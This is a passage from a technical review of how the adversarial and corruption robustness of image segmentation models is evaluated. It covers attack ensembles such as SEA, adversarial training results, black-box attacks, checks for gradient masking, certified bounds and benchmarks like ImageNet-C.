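| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4, 67.4 | 77.5, 38.4 | 36.9, 6.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7, 64.9 | 73.9, 41.3 | 38.6, 15.1 |
| Masked cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon | 88.6, 64.9 | 72.2, 35.2 | 29.4, 6.0 |
| SEA (all three) | 88.6, 64.9 | 71.7, 34.6 | 28.1, 5.5 |

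At 4/255 the ensemble is hardly better than Jensen-Shannon alone. At 8/255 it lowers accuracy by 2.2 points and mIoU by 3.8 points more than the best single attack. Most of the extra drop in mIoU comes from combining attacks rather than from the balanced loss, which was designed for mIoU. The masked and Jensen-Shannon losses leave mIoU at 40.6% and 41.3% separately but 35.2% together, and adding the balanced loss lowers it by only another 0.6 points. Combining attacks probably helps because the search can choose, for each image, which classes lose pixels and which gain false positives.

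According to Croce and colleagues, SEA lowers accuracy by up to 17.2 points more than SegPGD. But SEA used three runs to SegPGD's one, and SegPGD also had a weaker optimiser. TsallisPGD is a fairer comparison, because Matyasko and colleagues ran it with the same optimiser as SEA on what appears to be the same model. At 8/255, a single run of TsallisPGD came within about a point of SEA's accuracy with a third of the compute, and at 12/255 it came within 2.6 points. TsallisPGD would be a natural fourth attack to add to SEA.

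The name SEA refers to two different tests. Halmosi and colleagues used the version from an earlier preprint, which had four losses:

- the Jensen-Shannon divergence
- the masked cross-entropy
- a balanced cross-entropy, which weights correct and wrong pixels as SegPGD does
- a masked spherical loss, which scales each pixel's logits to length 1 and then lowers the correct class's logit

The balanced loss in this list balances correct pixels against wrong ones, whereas the loss of the same name in the final version balances the classes, so the earlier set has no attack aimed at mIoU. A paper that reports an "SEA score" should state which version it used.

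### Ten attacks on street scenes

Halmosi and colleagues added the two PAdam attacks and four minimum-perturbation attacks (ALMA prox, PDPGD, and DAG with two step sizes) to the four attacks in the earlier SEA. If PDPGD is left out and ALMA prox runs for its usual 500 iterations, the set needs up to 2,500 iterations per image. They ran it on 28 models, 22 of which had some form of adversarial training.

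They report these image-wise mIoU scores (NmIoU, in %) for the DeepLabv3 models on Cityscapes at a radius of 8/255. "Half" and "fully" refer to the share of adversarial images in the training batches.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT (half) | PGD (half) | SegPGD-AT (half) | PGD (fully) | SegPGD (fully) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 48.28 | 45.91 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| PAdam, cross-entropy | 1.39 | 1.09 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
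| PAdam, cosine | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| SEA, masked cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 18.13 | 26.23 |
| SEA, masked spherical | 1.53 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 20.95 | 28.41 |
| SEA, balanced cross-entropy | 1.73 | 2.81 | 1.20 | 2.43 | 17.74 | 25.48 |
| ALMA prox | 1.87 | 1.35 | 1.73 | 1.37 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
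| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 | 9.88 | 1.75 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
| DAG, step 0.003 | 1.04 | 20.80 | 13.24 | 9.31 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| DAG, step 0.001 | 5.48 | 45.29 | 35.25 | 27.67 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| Worst of ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

PAdam with the cosine loss is the best single attack on the ordinary model and on all three half adversarial ones. Jensen-Shannon is the best on the fully adversarial PGD model, and PAdam with cross-entropy is the best on the fully adversarial SegPGD model. A tester who had run only the Jensen-Shannon attack would have overstated NmIoU by 3.3 points on this last model, but barely at all on the other five.

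Halmosi and colleagues write that the combined attack is often much stronger than any single one. That holds in relative terms for the half adversarial models, where DDC-AT falls from 0.64% to 0.02%, but the model has no robustness at either score. On the two fully adversarial models, the combination beats the best single attack by 1.3 points, and by 2.1 and 3.4 points on pixel accuracy.

The fully adversarial models scored slightly higher under DAG than without an attack. A tester can rule out such an increase by adding the unaltered image to the candidates, which takes one forward pass.

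Halmosi and colleagues also counted how often each attack gave the lowest mIoU on an image. On the tiny PIR-AT model, the four SEA attacks together did so on 87% of the images, the two PAdam attacks on 12%, and the four minimum-perturbation attacks on less than 1%. PAdam was the most damaging attack on some images even though it is clearly weaker on average than the best SEA attacks on this model. The minimum-perturbation attacks gave the lowest mIoU on at most about 5% of the images for any of the 12 models counted.

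Halmosi and colleagues conclude that every attack contributes. The counts strongly support combining SEA with PAdam, but only weakly support adding the other four attacks when the radius is fixed. Testing the tiny PIR-AT model without those four would change the result on fewer than 1% of images.

### The models that failed

These combined tests overturned most earlier claims of robust segmentation. DDC-AT, an adversarial training method that divides pixels into groups and adds branches to the network, had seemed to work. Croce and colleagues measured 0.2% pixel accuracy for its PASCAL VOC model at a radius of only 2/255, and 0.0% at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues got 0.00% at 8/255 for the same method, although they prepared the images differently and used other attacks.

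The next table shows more of their results for PASCAL VOC at 8/255 (in %). They trained the SegPGD-AT model themselves with the original code. All the models use PSPNet except the last, which uses UPerNet.

| Model | Adversarial images in training | Accuracy, unattacked | Accuracy, attacked | CmIoU, unattacked | CmIoU, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 91.85 | 0.00 | 68.87 | 0.00 |
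| DDC-AT | half | 91.42 | 0.00 | 67.53 | 0.00 |
| PGD | half | 91.23 | 0.51 | 66.73 | 0.06 |
| SegPGD-AT | half | 88.19 | 0.19 | 51.59 | 0.02 |
| PGD | all | 79.26 | 39.25 | 24.31 | 5.37 |
| SegPGD | all | 79.12 | 46.15 | 23.27 | 5.88 |
| Tiny PIR-AT | all | 92.75 | 71.84 | 72.09 | 32.79 |

No model trained on half adversarial images kept more than 0.51% on any metric, on either dataset. Halmosi and colleagues consider the share of adversarial images the decisive factor, and the two SegPGD rows support this. Accuracy under attack rises from 0.19% when half the training images are adversarial to 46.15% when all of them are, with training otherwise the same. They tested only these two shares, so it isn't clear at what share between them robustness appears.

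With full adversarial training, these networks' CmIoU on unattacked images fell from 69% to less than 25%. The PIR-AT model avoided this loss even though it was also trained only on adversarial images. Its different network isn't the main reason, because a PSPNet that Croce and colleagues trained with PIR-AT reached 68.9% mIoU on unattacked images. Under attack at 8/255, this PSPNet kept 50.6% accuracy and 11.2% mIoU.

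### Starting from a robust classifier

A segmentation network has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into a label map. Researchers usually start with a backbone from an ImageNet classifier, because far more images have class labels than label maps. But an ordinary classifier isn't robust, so the network has to gain all its robustness from adversarial training on the smaller segmentation dataset.

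PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training) starts from an adversarially trained classifier. The decoder still starts with random weights, and the rest of the procedure is standard. Croce and colleagues generate the training images with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, at a radius of 4/255.

The starting point matters most when training is short. Each of the k attack steps in adversarial training takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so adversarial training takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. The table compares pixel accuracy (in %) for six ways of training the tiny UPerNet on PASCAL VOC. Compute is given relative to the setting that uses the least, which is set to 1. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

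| Initial backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Relative cost | Unattacked | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 1 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 1 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 6 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 2 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 2 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 12 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 71.5 |

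Fifty epochs with two attack steps are enough to train a robust ImageNet classifier, but the first row shows that they fail completely for segmentation. On ADE20K, two-step training from an ordinary backbone gave 0.4% accuracy under attack at 4/255, even after 128 epochs. Croce and colleagues think adversarial training is harder for segmentation because the attack is harder. Two steps may be enough to change one label but not several hundred thousand, so the model learns to withstand only weak perturbations.

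That can't be the whole explanation, since two steps do work on PASCAL VOC with 300 epochs or a robust backbone. The amount of training probably matters too. The PASCAL VOC training set has 8,498 images, so the model sees about 425,000 adversarial images in 50 epochs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 50 epochs there would give about 64 million. A robust backbone already has the benefit of that longer training.

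PIR-AT therefore mainly saves time. With five attack steps, it matches 300 epochs of training from an ordinary backbone at both radii in a sixth of the time. This comparison excludes the time to train the robust classifier, which is fair when one is already available, for example from RobustBench.

### Whether PIR-AT counts as robust

Croce and colleagues present PIR-AT as the state of the art, with 71.7% accuracy at 8/255 and almost no loss of accuracy on unattacked images. Halmosi and colleagues measured nearly the same accuracy but concluded that none of the best-known models "can be considered significantly robust". The two groups disagree about what counts as robust rather than how strong the attacks were.

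The main evidence against PIR-AT is the steep fall in its NmIoU, which Halmosi and colleagues attribute to a size bias. The fall is poor evidence of such a bias, but their other results are harder to dismiss. The model lost much of its accuracy on object pixels and more than half of its CmIoU. For some photographs, a single attack changed its output completely. A car or medical scanner using such a model would not be safe from an attacker.

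They were also suspicious because robust classifiers usually lose some accuracy on unattacked images, while the PIR-AT models lose hardly any on PASCAL VOC. But the loss does appear on ADE20K, a harder dataset, where an ordinary UPerNet has 41.1% mIoU on unattacked images and the PIR-AT version has 31.7%.

The radius explains much of the disagreement. Halmosi and colleagues tested only at 8/255, which they describe as the training radius. That is true of the models they trained themselves, but Croce and colleagues trained theirs at 4/255. At 4/255, the tiny model keeps 88.6% accuracy and about 86% of its mIoU under SEA. It keeps less than half of its mIoU at 8/255 and less than a tenth at 12/255. An ordinary model of the same design drops to 4.9% accuracy at 1/255. So PIR-AT gives real robustness at the radius it was trained for and partial robustness at twice that radius. "Not significantly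 robust" is a fair description at 8/255 if the task depends on finding every object, but not at 4/255.

These scores also depend on reliable gradients, because SEA has no black-box attack. Croce and colleagues consider this a minor risk for adversarially trained models.

### Who uses SEA

Matyasko and colleagues (May 2026) describe SEA as the segmentation counterpart of AutoAttack. They adopt its image crop and shrinking radius, and use SEA to combine several versions of their own attack into one worst-case score. But the competing attacks they list each use only a single loss.

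Song and colleagues (January 2026) propose an adversarial training method, EroSeg-AT, and test it with an attack on the CW loss and with PGD at 10 and 20 iterations, but not with SEA. They report only mIoU, which for their best DeepLabv3 model on PASCAL VOC is 39.9% after 10 iterations and 26.6% after 20. The score falls by a third when the number of iterations doubles, so it is still far from its final level at 20. SEA uses 300 iterations per loss.

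The step size may have weakened the test further. Song and colleagues list a value of 0.001, which is probably the step size of their own attack. If they also used it for the PGD tests and started from the original image, PGD could change a colour value by at most 2.6 of the 8 permitted levels in 10 iterations, and by at most 5.1 in 20.

EroSeg-AT also trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, as did the models that fell to zero under the ten attacks. It leads the next best method by 0.6 points after 20 iterations, but a stronger test might well reduce both scores to almost zero, and their ranking would then mean little.

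Two papers are too few to measure how widely researchers use SEA, but they show that it isn't yet required in the way AutoAttack is for classifiers. Researchers can still publish a new segmentation defence with a test that results from 2023 and 2024 had already shown to be too weak.

A public leaderboard would help in comparing segmentation models, but RobustBench ranks only classifiers, and Croce, Halmosi, Song and their colleagues don't mention one for segmentation. They compare models by rerunning or retraining them, which takes a lot of computation and is sometimes inexact. The original SegPGD-AT model, for instance, isn't available for retesting. The greedy search would suit a leaderboard because it needs only the stored counts, which for PASCAL VOC come to about 91,000 numbers per model and attack. Anyone with a new attack could add its counts to the stored ones and recompute the worst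 case without repeating the older attacks.

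## Checking a segmentation result without gradients

All three attacks in SEA follow gradients, so a segmentation model that masks its gradients could defeat them all. AutoAttack includes Square Attack to guard against this, but SEA has no equivalent. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA may therefore overestimate the robustness of defences that mask gradients, and they leave designing a good black-box attack to future work. The gap matters for some published defences, including two that clean the image before segmenting it, one with a neural network and one with a classical noise filter. Their inventors tested these two only with short attacks, and stronger tests have broken similar defences for classifiers.

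### Why Square Attack is hard to carry over

To fool a classifier, Square Attack only has to reduce one margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and changing a square anywhere in the image can reduce it. In segmentation of a street scene, changing a square on the pavement mostly affects the labels near it, so the attacker needs useful changes all over the image.

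Segmentation models use context from distant parts of the image, which spreads the effect of a local change but can also help the model label the changed area correctly. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a motorcycle and its rider, where a model can use one to recognise the other. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded more often after the researchers removed the background around the objects.

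Successive changes also interfere with each other. *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) shows that one random change can flip a pixel to a wrong class and the next can flip it back. Gradient attacks have this problem too, but the gradient shows which pixels are close to returning to the correct class.

Another family of attacks doesn't carry over to segmentation, because success there is a matter of degree. Many attacks that see only a classifier's label start from a heavily altered image with the wrong label, then shrink the change while the label stays wrong. Chen and colleagues found that a segmentation model's mIoU recovers gradually as the noise shrinks, so no clear boundary separates success from failure. Their attack instead starts from the clean image and accepts a change if it lowers that image's mIoU. This criterion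 worked better than pixel accuracy.

Finally, every query is a forward pass on a large image. With AutoAttack's budget of 5,000 queries per image, the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC would take 7.2 million passes, on top of SEA's 2.6 million. Even that budget may be too small, because these images are much larger than CIFAR-10's.

### Attacks that query the model

Chen and colleagues' Discrete Linear Attack (DLA) uses only the predicted label map. It uses the first fifth of its queries to test stripe patterns that change every row or every column by +ε or −ε, and keeps the most damaging one. It then flips the signs in smaller and smaller blocks of the image, keeping each flip that lowers mIoU.

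The paper compared DLA with seven other attacks at a radius of 8/255. The table shows some of the results on 150 Cityscapes images, as mIoU in % after 50 and 200 queries. Bandits and SignHunter are classifier attacks that use queries to estimate the gradient or just its signs. The random attack adds faint noise to the whole image and keeps the noise if mIoU falls.

| Attack | PSPNet, 50 | PSPNet, 200 | SegFormer, 50 | SegFormer, 200 |
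|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Random | 48.8 | 47.2 | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| Square Attack | 48.5 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| SignHunter | 33.5 | 26.0 | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| Bandits | 20.8 | 17.6 | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| DLA | 2.1 | 2.1 | 18.1 | 17.8 |

Square Attack did about as well as random noise on PSPNet, but the comparison probably understates its strength because it had at most 200 queries and its first squares covered 5% of the image instead of AutoAttack's 80%. The standard version also starts from vertical stripes at ±ε, much like DLA. In a separate experiment by Chen and colleagues, vertical stripes left SegFormer with about 17.5% mIoU after 50 queries, so Square Attack's result of 56.7% is odd. Perhaps the tested version omitted the stripes, or perhaps shifting red, green and blue independently, as Square Attack does, makes a difference.

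The drop from the unattacked scores is also suspicious. Ten queries of the random attack can change a colour value by at most 5 of the 255 steps, and usually change it by about one, yet they lowered SegFormer's score from 80.4% to 59.2%. The next 190 queries lowered it by only 3 more points. Part of the first drop may come from a difference in scoring or image preparation, so the table is better for comparing attacks than for judging the damage each one does.

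DLA is the strongest attack in the table, but it gains little from searching. It left SegFormer with 18.9% after 10 queries and 17.8% after 200, so the stripes cause nearly all of the damage. A model trained to withstand perturbations of this size may well be unaffected by stripes, and Chen and colleagues tested only undefended models.

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) did attack adversarially trained models, but under a different threat model. Its attack changes only about 5% of the pixels, but it can set each colour value in those pixels to 0 or 255. It too has access only to predicted labels, and it is allowed 1,000 queries per image. It reduced the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 trained with DDC-AT from 82.8% to 29.7% on PASCAL VOC and from 71.0% to 42.8% on Cityscapes. Because the attack needs so many queries, the test used only 100 images per dataset. The attacked images lie far outside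 the ℓ∞ ball, so a tester can't add them to SEA's worst case.

SegPAR's scoring rule is more useful for a standard test than the attack itself. The rule gives +1 for a pixel that leaves its original class, −1 for one that returns to it, and 0 for one that moves between two wrong classes. A simple search might instead reward every label change between steps, including returns to the original class. With SegPAR's rule, Sparse-RS, an older random-search attack, reduced DeepLabV3's mIoU on PASCAL VOC to 25.8% instead of 42.3% while changing the same number of pixels. The rule didn't help every attack on Cityscapes, where larger images make new errors harder to find by chance. Still, a version of Square Attack for segmentation could use the rule and keep its perturbations within the ℓ∞ ball.

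### Attacks carried over from another model

A transfer attack computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and tries it on another. It needs no gradients from the model under test and only one forward pass per image. But a perturbation often exploits peculiarities of the surrogate. *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well perturbations transfer at 8/255 with 10 iterations per attack. The perturbations in this table come from a DeepLabv3 network with a ResNet50 backbone, and the values are mIoU in % on PASCAL VOC. The unattacked scores follow from the success rates the paper reports.

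| Attack | Same model | DeepLabv3+, ResNet101 | FCN, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 78 | 65 |
| PGD | 9.4 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| SegPGD | 11.3 | 56.6 | 60.3 |
| Combined attack | 8.3 | 20.1 | 31.0 |

PGD nearly destroys the surrogate's predictions but lowers the score of the FCN, which has a very different backbone, by only about 8 points. SegPGD transfers even worse, so the best white-box loss isn't necessarily the best one for transfer attacks. The combined attack adds three techniques from classification to PGD: it computes the gradient at a point further along the momentum direction, randomly resizes and pads the image, and blurs the gradient. All three make the perturbation depend less on the surrogate's details.

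SegTrans pursues the same aim by computing gradients, at each iteration, on five copies of the image in which only randomly chosen rectangles remain visible. This keeps the perturbation from relying on one particular context. With an FCN as the surrogate, it reduced a DeepLabV3+ from 75.6% to 13.0% mIoU on PASCAL VOC, while PGD reduced it to 37.7%. The paper claims a drop of more than 50 points across its settings, but many of the drops in its results table are smaller, some below 30 points. *FSPGD* (2025) attacks the surrogate's internal features instead of its output, and reports better transfer than SegPGD and CosPGD.

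A few queries to the target model can make transfer attacks much more reliable. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) attacks several surrogates at once using a weighted sum of their losses. It tests the result on the target, raises or lowers one surrogate's weight, and keeps the weight that makes the attack most effective. With at most 20 queries and a perturbation limit of 8/255, this reduced PSPNet and DeepLabV3 models to 0.9–1.55% mIoU. However, all the surrogates had a ResNet50 backbone, and the targets had ResNet50 or the closely related ResNet101.

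None of these attacks is ready to replace Square Attack in a standard test. SegPAR uses the wrong threat model. DLA's is right, but there is little evidence of how well it works on defended networks. Transfer attacks need little compute and stay inside the ball, but their success depends on the surrogate, and nobody can choose one in advance that suits every future defence. SegTrans reduced two adversarially trained DeepLabV3+ models to below 40% mIoU, but white-box attacks have reduced several such models to almost zero. Nobody seems to have tried a black-box attack on a segmentation model with deliberately masked gradients, such as one with a k-winners-take-all backbone. An attack that succeeded there after SEA had failed would belong in the ensemble.

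### Signs of masking to look for

Until then, testers can look for masking with a few cheap checks.

The first check concerns the scale of the logits. SEA's three losses all use softmax probabilities, so their gradients vanish at any pixel where the correct class's probability rounds to 1. SEA has no counterpart to AutoAttack's DLR loss or FAB. The tester can count the pixels with a stored probability of exactly 1, divide all logits by 10 or 100, and run the attack again. If accuracy under attack then clearly falls, the original score was too high.

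The tester can also check whether the gradient correctly predicts changes in the loss. Moving every colour value by a tiny amount h in the direction of the gradient's sign should raise the loss by about h times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For a sum of 100 and h = 0.0001, the rise should be about 0.01. If the loss often falls instead, or rises by a very different amount, the gradient is unreliable. The tester should try several values of h, because a loss surface can be smooth at a tiny scale and jagged at the scale of an attack step.

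If the defence adds something to an existing model, the third check is a transfer attack from that model, as with the Stable Neural ODE classifier. For segmentation, the tester should compare the transfer attack with SEA image by image, and has reason to distrust the gradients if the transfer attack does better on most images or by wide margins. Doing better on a few images is weak evidence, because even a weaker attack such as PAdam beats SEA on some images.

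A short random search can start from SEA's final images and use SegPAR's scoring rule to decide which changes to keep. Running 5,000 queries on each of 20 images takes 100,000 passes, less than 4% of what SEA needs for PASCAL VOC. The search should get a few extra pixels misclassified, but if changing random squares lowers the remaining accuracy substantially, the gradient attack missed a large weakness in the model.

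Croce and colleagues instead checked that accuracy on their model fell to zero as the perturbation radius grew, and concluded that the gradients were valid. This rules out gradients that are useless everywhere, but not partial masking, because even a badly guided attack can succeed if the radius is large enough. An operator like MeanSparse, which hides only small changes in the features, would probably pass this check.

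Croce and colleagues also argue that gradient masking is "typically not an issue" after adversarial training. Results on classifiers mostly support this, though the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues is an exception. For segmentation, Croce and colleagues cite their own experiments, but these use only gradient attacks, so they can't show whether gradient attacks miss anything.

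This argument is safest for models like PIR-AT, which are ordinary networks trained against several steps of PGD. It doesn't extend to a defence that adds a denoiser, rounding or an unusual layer, even if the underlying network is adversarially trained. It isn't needed for models such as DDC-AT, where gradient attacks already reach 0%.

### Certified lower bounds

Another way to avoid relying on gradients is to prove that no attack can succeed. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for classifiers in 2019, does this by changing the model. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the image many times and returns the class that the original classifier f predicts most often:

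$$\bar f(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb P_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. If the winning class has a share of at least $p_A$ > ½ of the votes, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and in the worst case this lowers the share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma)$. That is still above one half as long as r is below R. With σ = 0.25 and a share of 90%, R is 0.32.

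Nobody can compute the exact share for a deep network, so the tester estimates it from samples. As *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) explains, the tester uses a small first batch to pick the class and a larger second batch to compute a lower bound on its share. Suppose all 100 samples in the second batch are assigned that class. If the true share were below 0.933, this would happen with probability below 0.001. With an allowed error of 0.001, the tester can therefore use $p_A$ = 0.933, which gives a radius of about 1.50σ.

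*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extends the method to segmentation. Its algorithm, SegCertify, lets the model abstain on pixels whose labels are unstable under noise. Without abstention, one unstable pixel spoils the result for the whole image. If the tester treats the label map as one class, that pixel keeps changing the class, and if the tester certifies each pixel separately and takes the smallest radius, it lowers the radius for all. In SegCertify, the tester chooses a threshold τ of at least ½, and a pixel gets a label only if the test shows that its top class accounts for more than a share τ of predictions under noise. All labelled pixels then have the same radius, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$.

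Every pixel uses the same noisy images, so 100 samples take 100 forward passes, far fewer than SEA's 1,800. But if each of 100,000 pixels had its own error probability of 0.001, about 100 could be falsely certified. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error probability by the number of pixels, which leaves $10^{-8}$ for each. With 100 unanimous votes, the proven share is then only 0.832, and the radius shrinks from 1.50σ to about 0.96σ. It takes 267 unanimous votes to get back to 1.50σ.

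Dividing the error over many pixels makes the model more likely to abstain on pixels with split votes. At τ = 0.75 and an error of 0.001, a pixel tested alone can have up to 11 dissenting votes out of 100 and still get its label, but only three if the error is divided over 100,000 pixels. Fischer and colleagues observe that the model abstains mainly where classes meet. This affects small objects more because a larger share of their pixels is on the edge. For example, a bird of 10 × 10 pixels has 36 of its 100 pixels there.

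Fischer and colleagues state that a labelled pixel keeps its label throughout the radius, but their proof shows only that the same class keeps the most votes. Its share may still fall below τ, and then the model would abstain on the altered image. A certificate also does not show that the label is correct, so they report certified accuracy, which counts only pixels that are both certified and correct. It reached 88% on Cityscapes and 55% on Pascal Context, with mIoUs of about 60% and 20%.

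Later work keeps this basic scheme. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by certifying a broader class, such as vehicle instead of car, where the exact class is unstable. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applies smoothing to medical images. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the segmentation version to certify maps showing which pixels mattered to a classifier's decision.

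Masked gradients can't inflate a certificate, because it depends only on votes. But the certificate can't serve as a lower bound to pair with SEA's upper bound, because it applies to the smoothed model, not the network that SEA attacked, and covers only perturbations of limited ℓ2 length. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius is 0.17. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every value of a 512 × 512 image by 8/255 makes a change of length 27.8, about 165 times as long. A change of length 0.17 spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by only a twentieth of one colour step.

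## Testing against noise, blur and weather

Fog, a shaky camera or heavy image compression can make a vision model fail even without an attacker. The standard classification test for such failures is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies the same corruptions to the test images for every model and measures average rather than worst-case accuracy. Because the corruptions are fixed, a weak attack can't inflate the score as it can in an adversarial test. However, it is hard to choose corruptions that represent the conditions a model will face in use.

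### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of every ImageNet validation image. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and supply four others for tuning a model: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

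Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the model misclassifies under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5 E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AlexNet misclassifies 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of foggy images at the five severities, and a newer network misclassifies 30, 40, 50, 60 and 75%. The newer network's corruption error for fog is 255/350, or 73%.

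A second measure, the relative mCE, first subtracts each network's error on unaltered images. If these errors are 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for the newer network, the relative error for fog is (255 − 119.5)/(350 − 217.5), or 102%. The newer network does better at every severity, but overall, fog raises its error slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in ResNet-50, a common classifier with an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. They concluded that its gains under corruption came mostly from better accuracy in general. The relative measure is misleading on its own, though, because a model that misclassifies every image can't get worse and scores a perfect 0%.

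### Saturation and familiar corruptions

ResNet-50 models have improved a lot since then. The top model on the project's leaderboard, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, has an mCE of 53.6% and an error of 24.2% on unaltered images. It used DeepAugment and AugMix, which both distort the training images.

RobustBench also ranks models on corrupted CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images. In May 2022, Croce and colleagues corrected an error in its ImageNet test, which had enlarged and cropped images that were already the right size. The correction swapped the top two models. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) had already mentioned the problem of differences in image preparation. The ImageNet-C project recommends using its stored image files rather than generating corruptions during the test, so that everyone uses the same images.

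In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests unfamiliar conditions, because many current models train on pictures scraped from the web, which already include noise, blur, snow and compression. They easily found such pictures by searching LAION, a large collection of web images, for the names of the corruptions. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two image sets' features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C, which uses six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid shapes. Model scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C had levelled off, but scores on LAION-C still varied widely.

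This is good evidence of overlap, but it doesn't show how much of the models' progress comes from it. The wide range on LAION-C is weaker evidence, since Li and colleagues chose the distortions partly for their difficulty. Overlap also matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a model works in fog. ImageNet-C can still test that for its own version of fog, but it is less useful for predicting how a web-trained model will handle something new.

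Other benchmarks use different corruptions. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes a companion set of ten corruptions that look as different as possible from the originals. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) introduced corruptions that account for the scene's geometry. RobustBench added these for ImageNet but still sorts its models by ImageNet-C. Adding corruptions doesn't necessarily make a test better, because many overlap. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) counts two corruptions as overlapping if models that withstand one tend to withstand the other, and criticises existing benchmarks for choosing corruptions without an objective criterion.

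### The first large segmentation benchmark

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Kamann and Rother, 2019) applied 19 corruptions to Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, producing almost 400,000 images. Sixteen of the corruptions came from ImageNet-C and its tuning set. The other three imitate the effects of real cameras: noise that is stronger in dark areas, lens blur that grows towards the edges of the image, and barrel distortion.

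The table shows some of their Cityscapes results as mIoU in %. The noise column averages only the three lowest severities because noise lowers mIoU so much. MobileNet-V2 and Xception-71 are backbones, and GSCNN is a network with a separate branch for object shapes.

| Network | Unaltered | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | JPEG | Snow | Fog | Barrel distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 49.0 | 6.4 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 47.4 | 65.5 |
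| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 14.9 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 71.0 |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 53.2 | 11.0 | 21.4 | 8.4 | 34.4 | 43.4 |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 58.4 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 67.9 | 42.7 |

GSCNN was the best of these networks on unaltered images and in fog, but the worst under Gaussian noise and JPEG compression. Most models lost about 2 points under the realistic lens blur, far less than under defocus blur.

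DeepLabv3+ models that scored higher on clean images usually lost less of their score under corruption, but this didn't hold for every design. Kamann and Rother replaced one module of the Xception-71 model with a Dense Prediction Cell, which an automatic search had optimised for clean images. This raised mIoU on clean images from 78.6% to 78.8% but lowered it under Gaussian noise from 14.9% to 7.3%.

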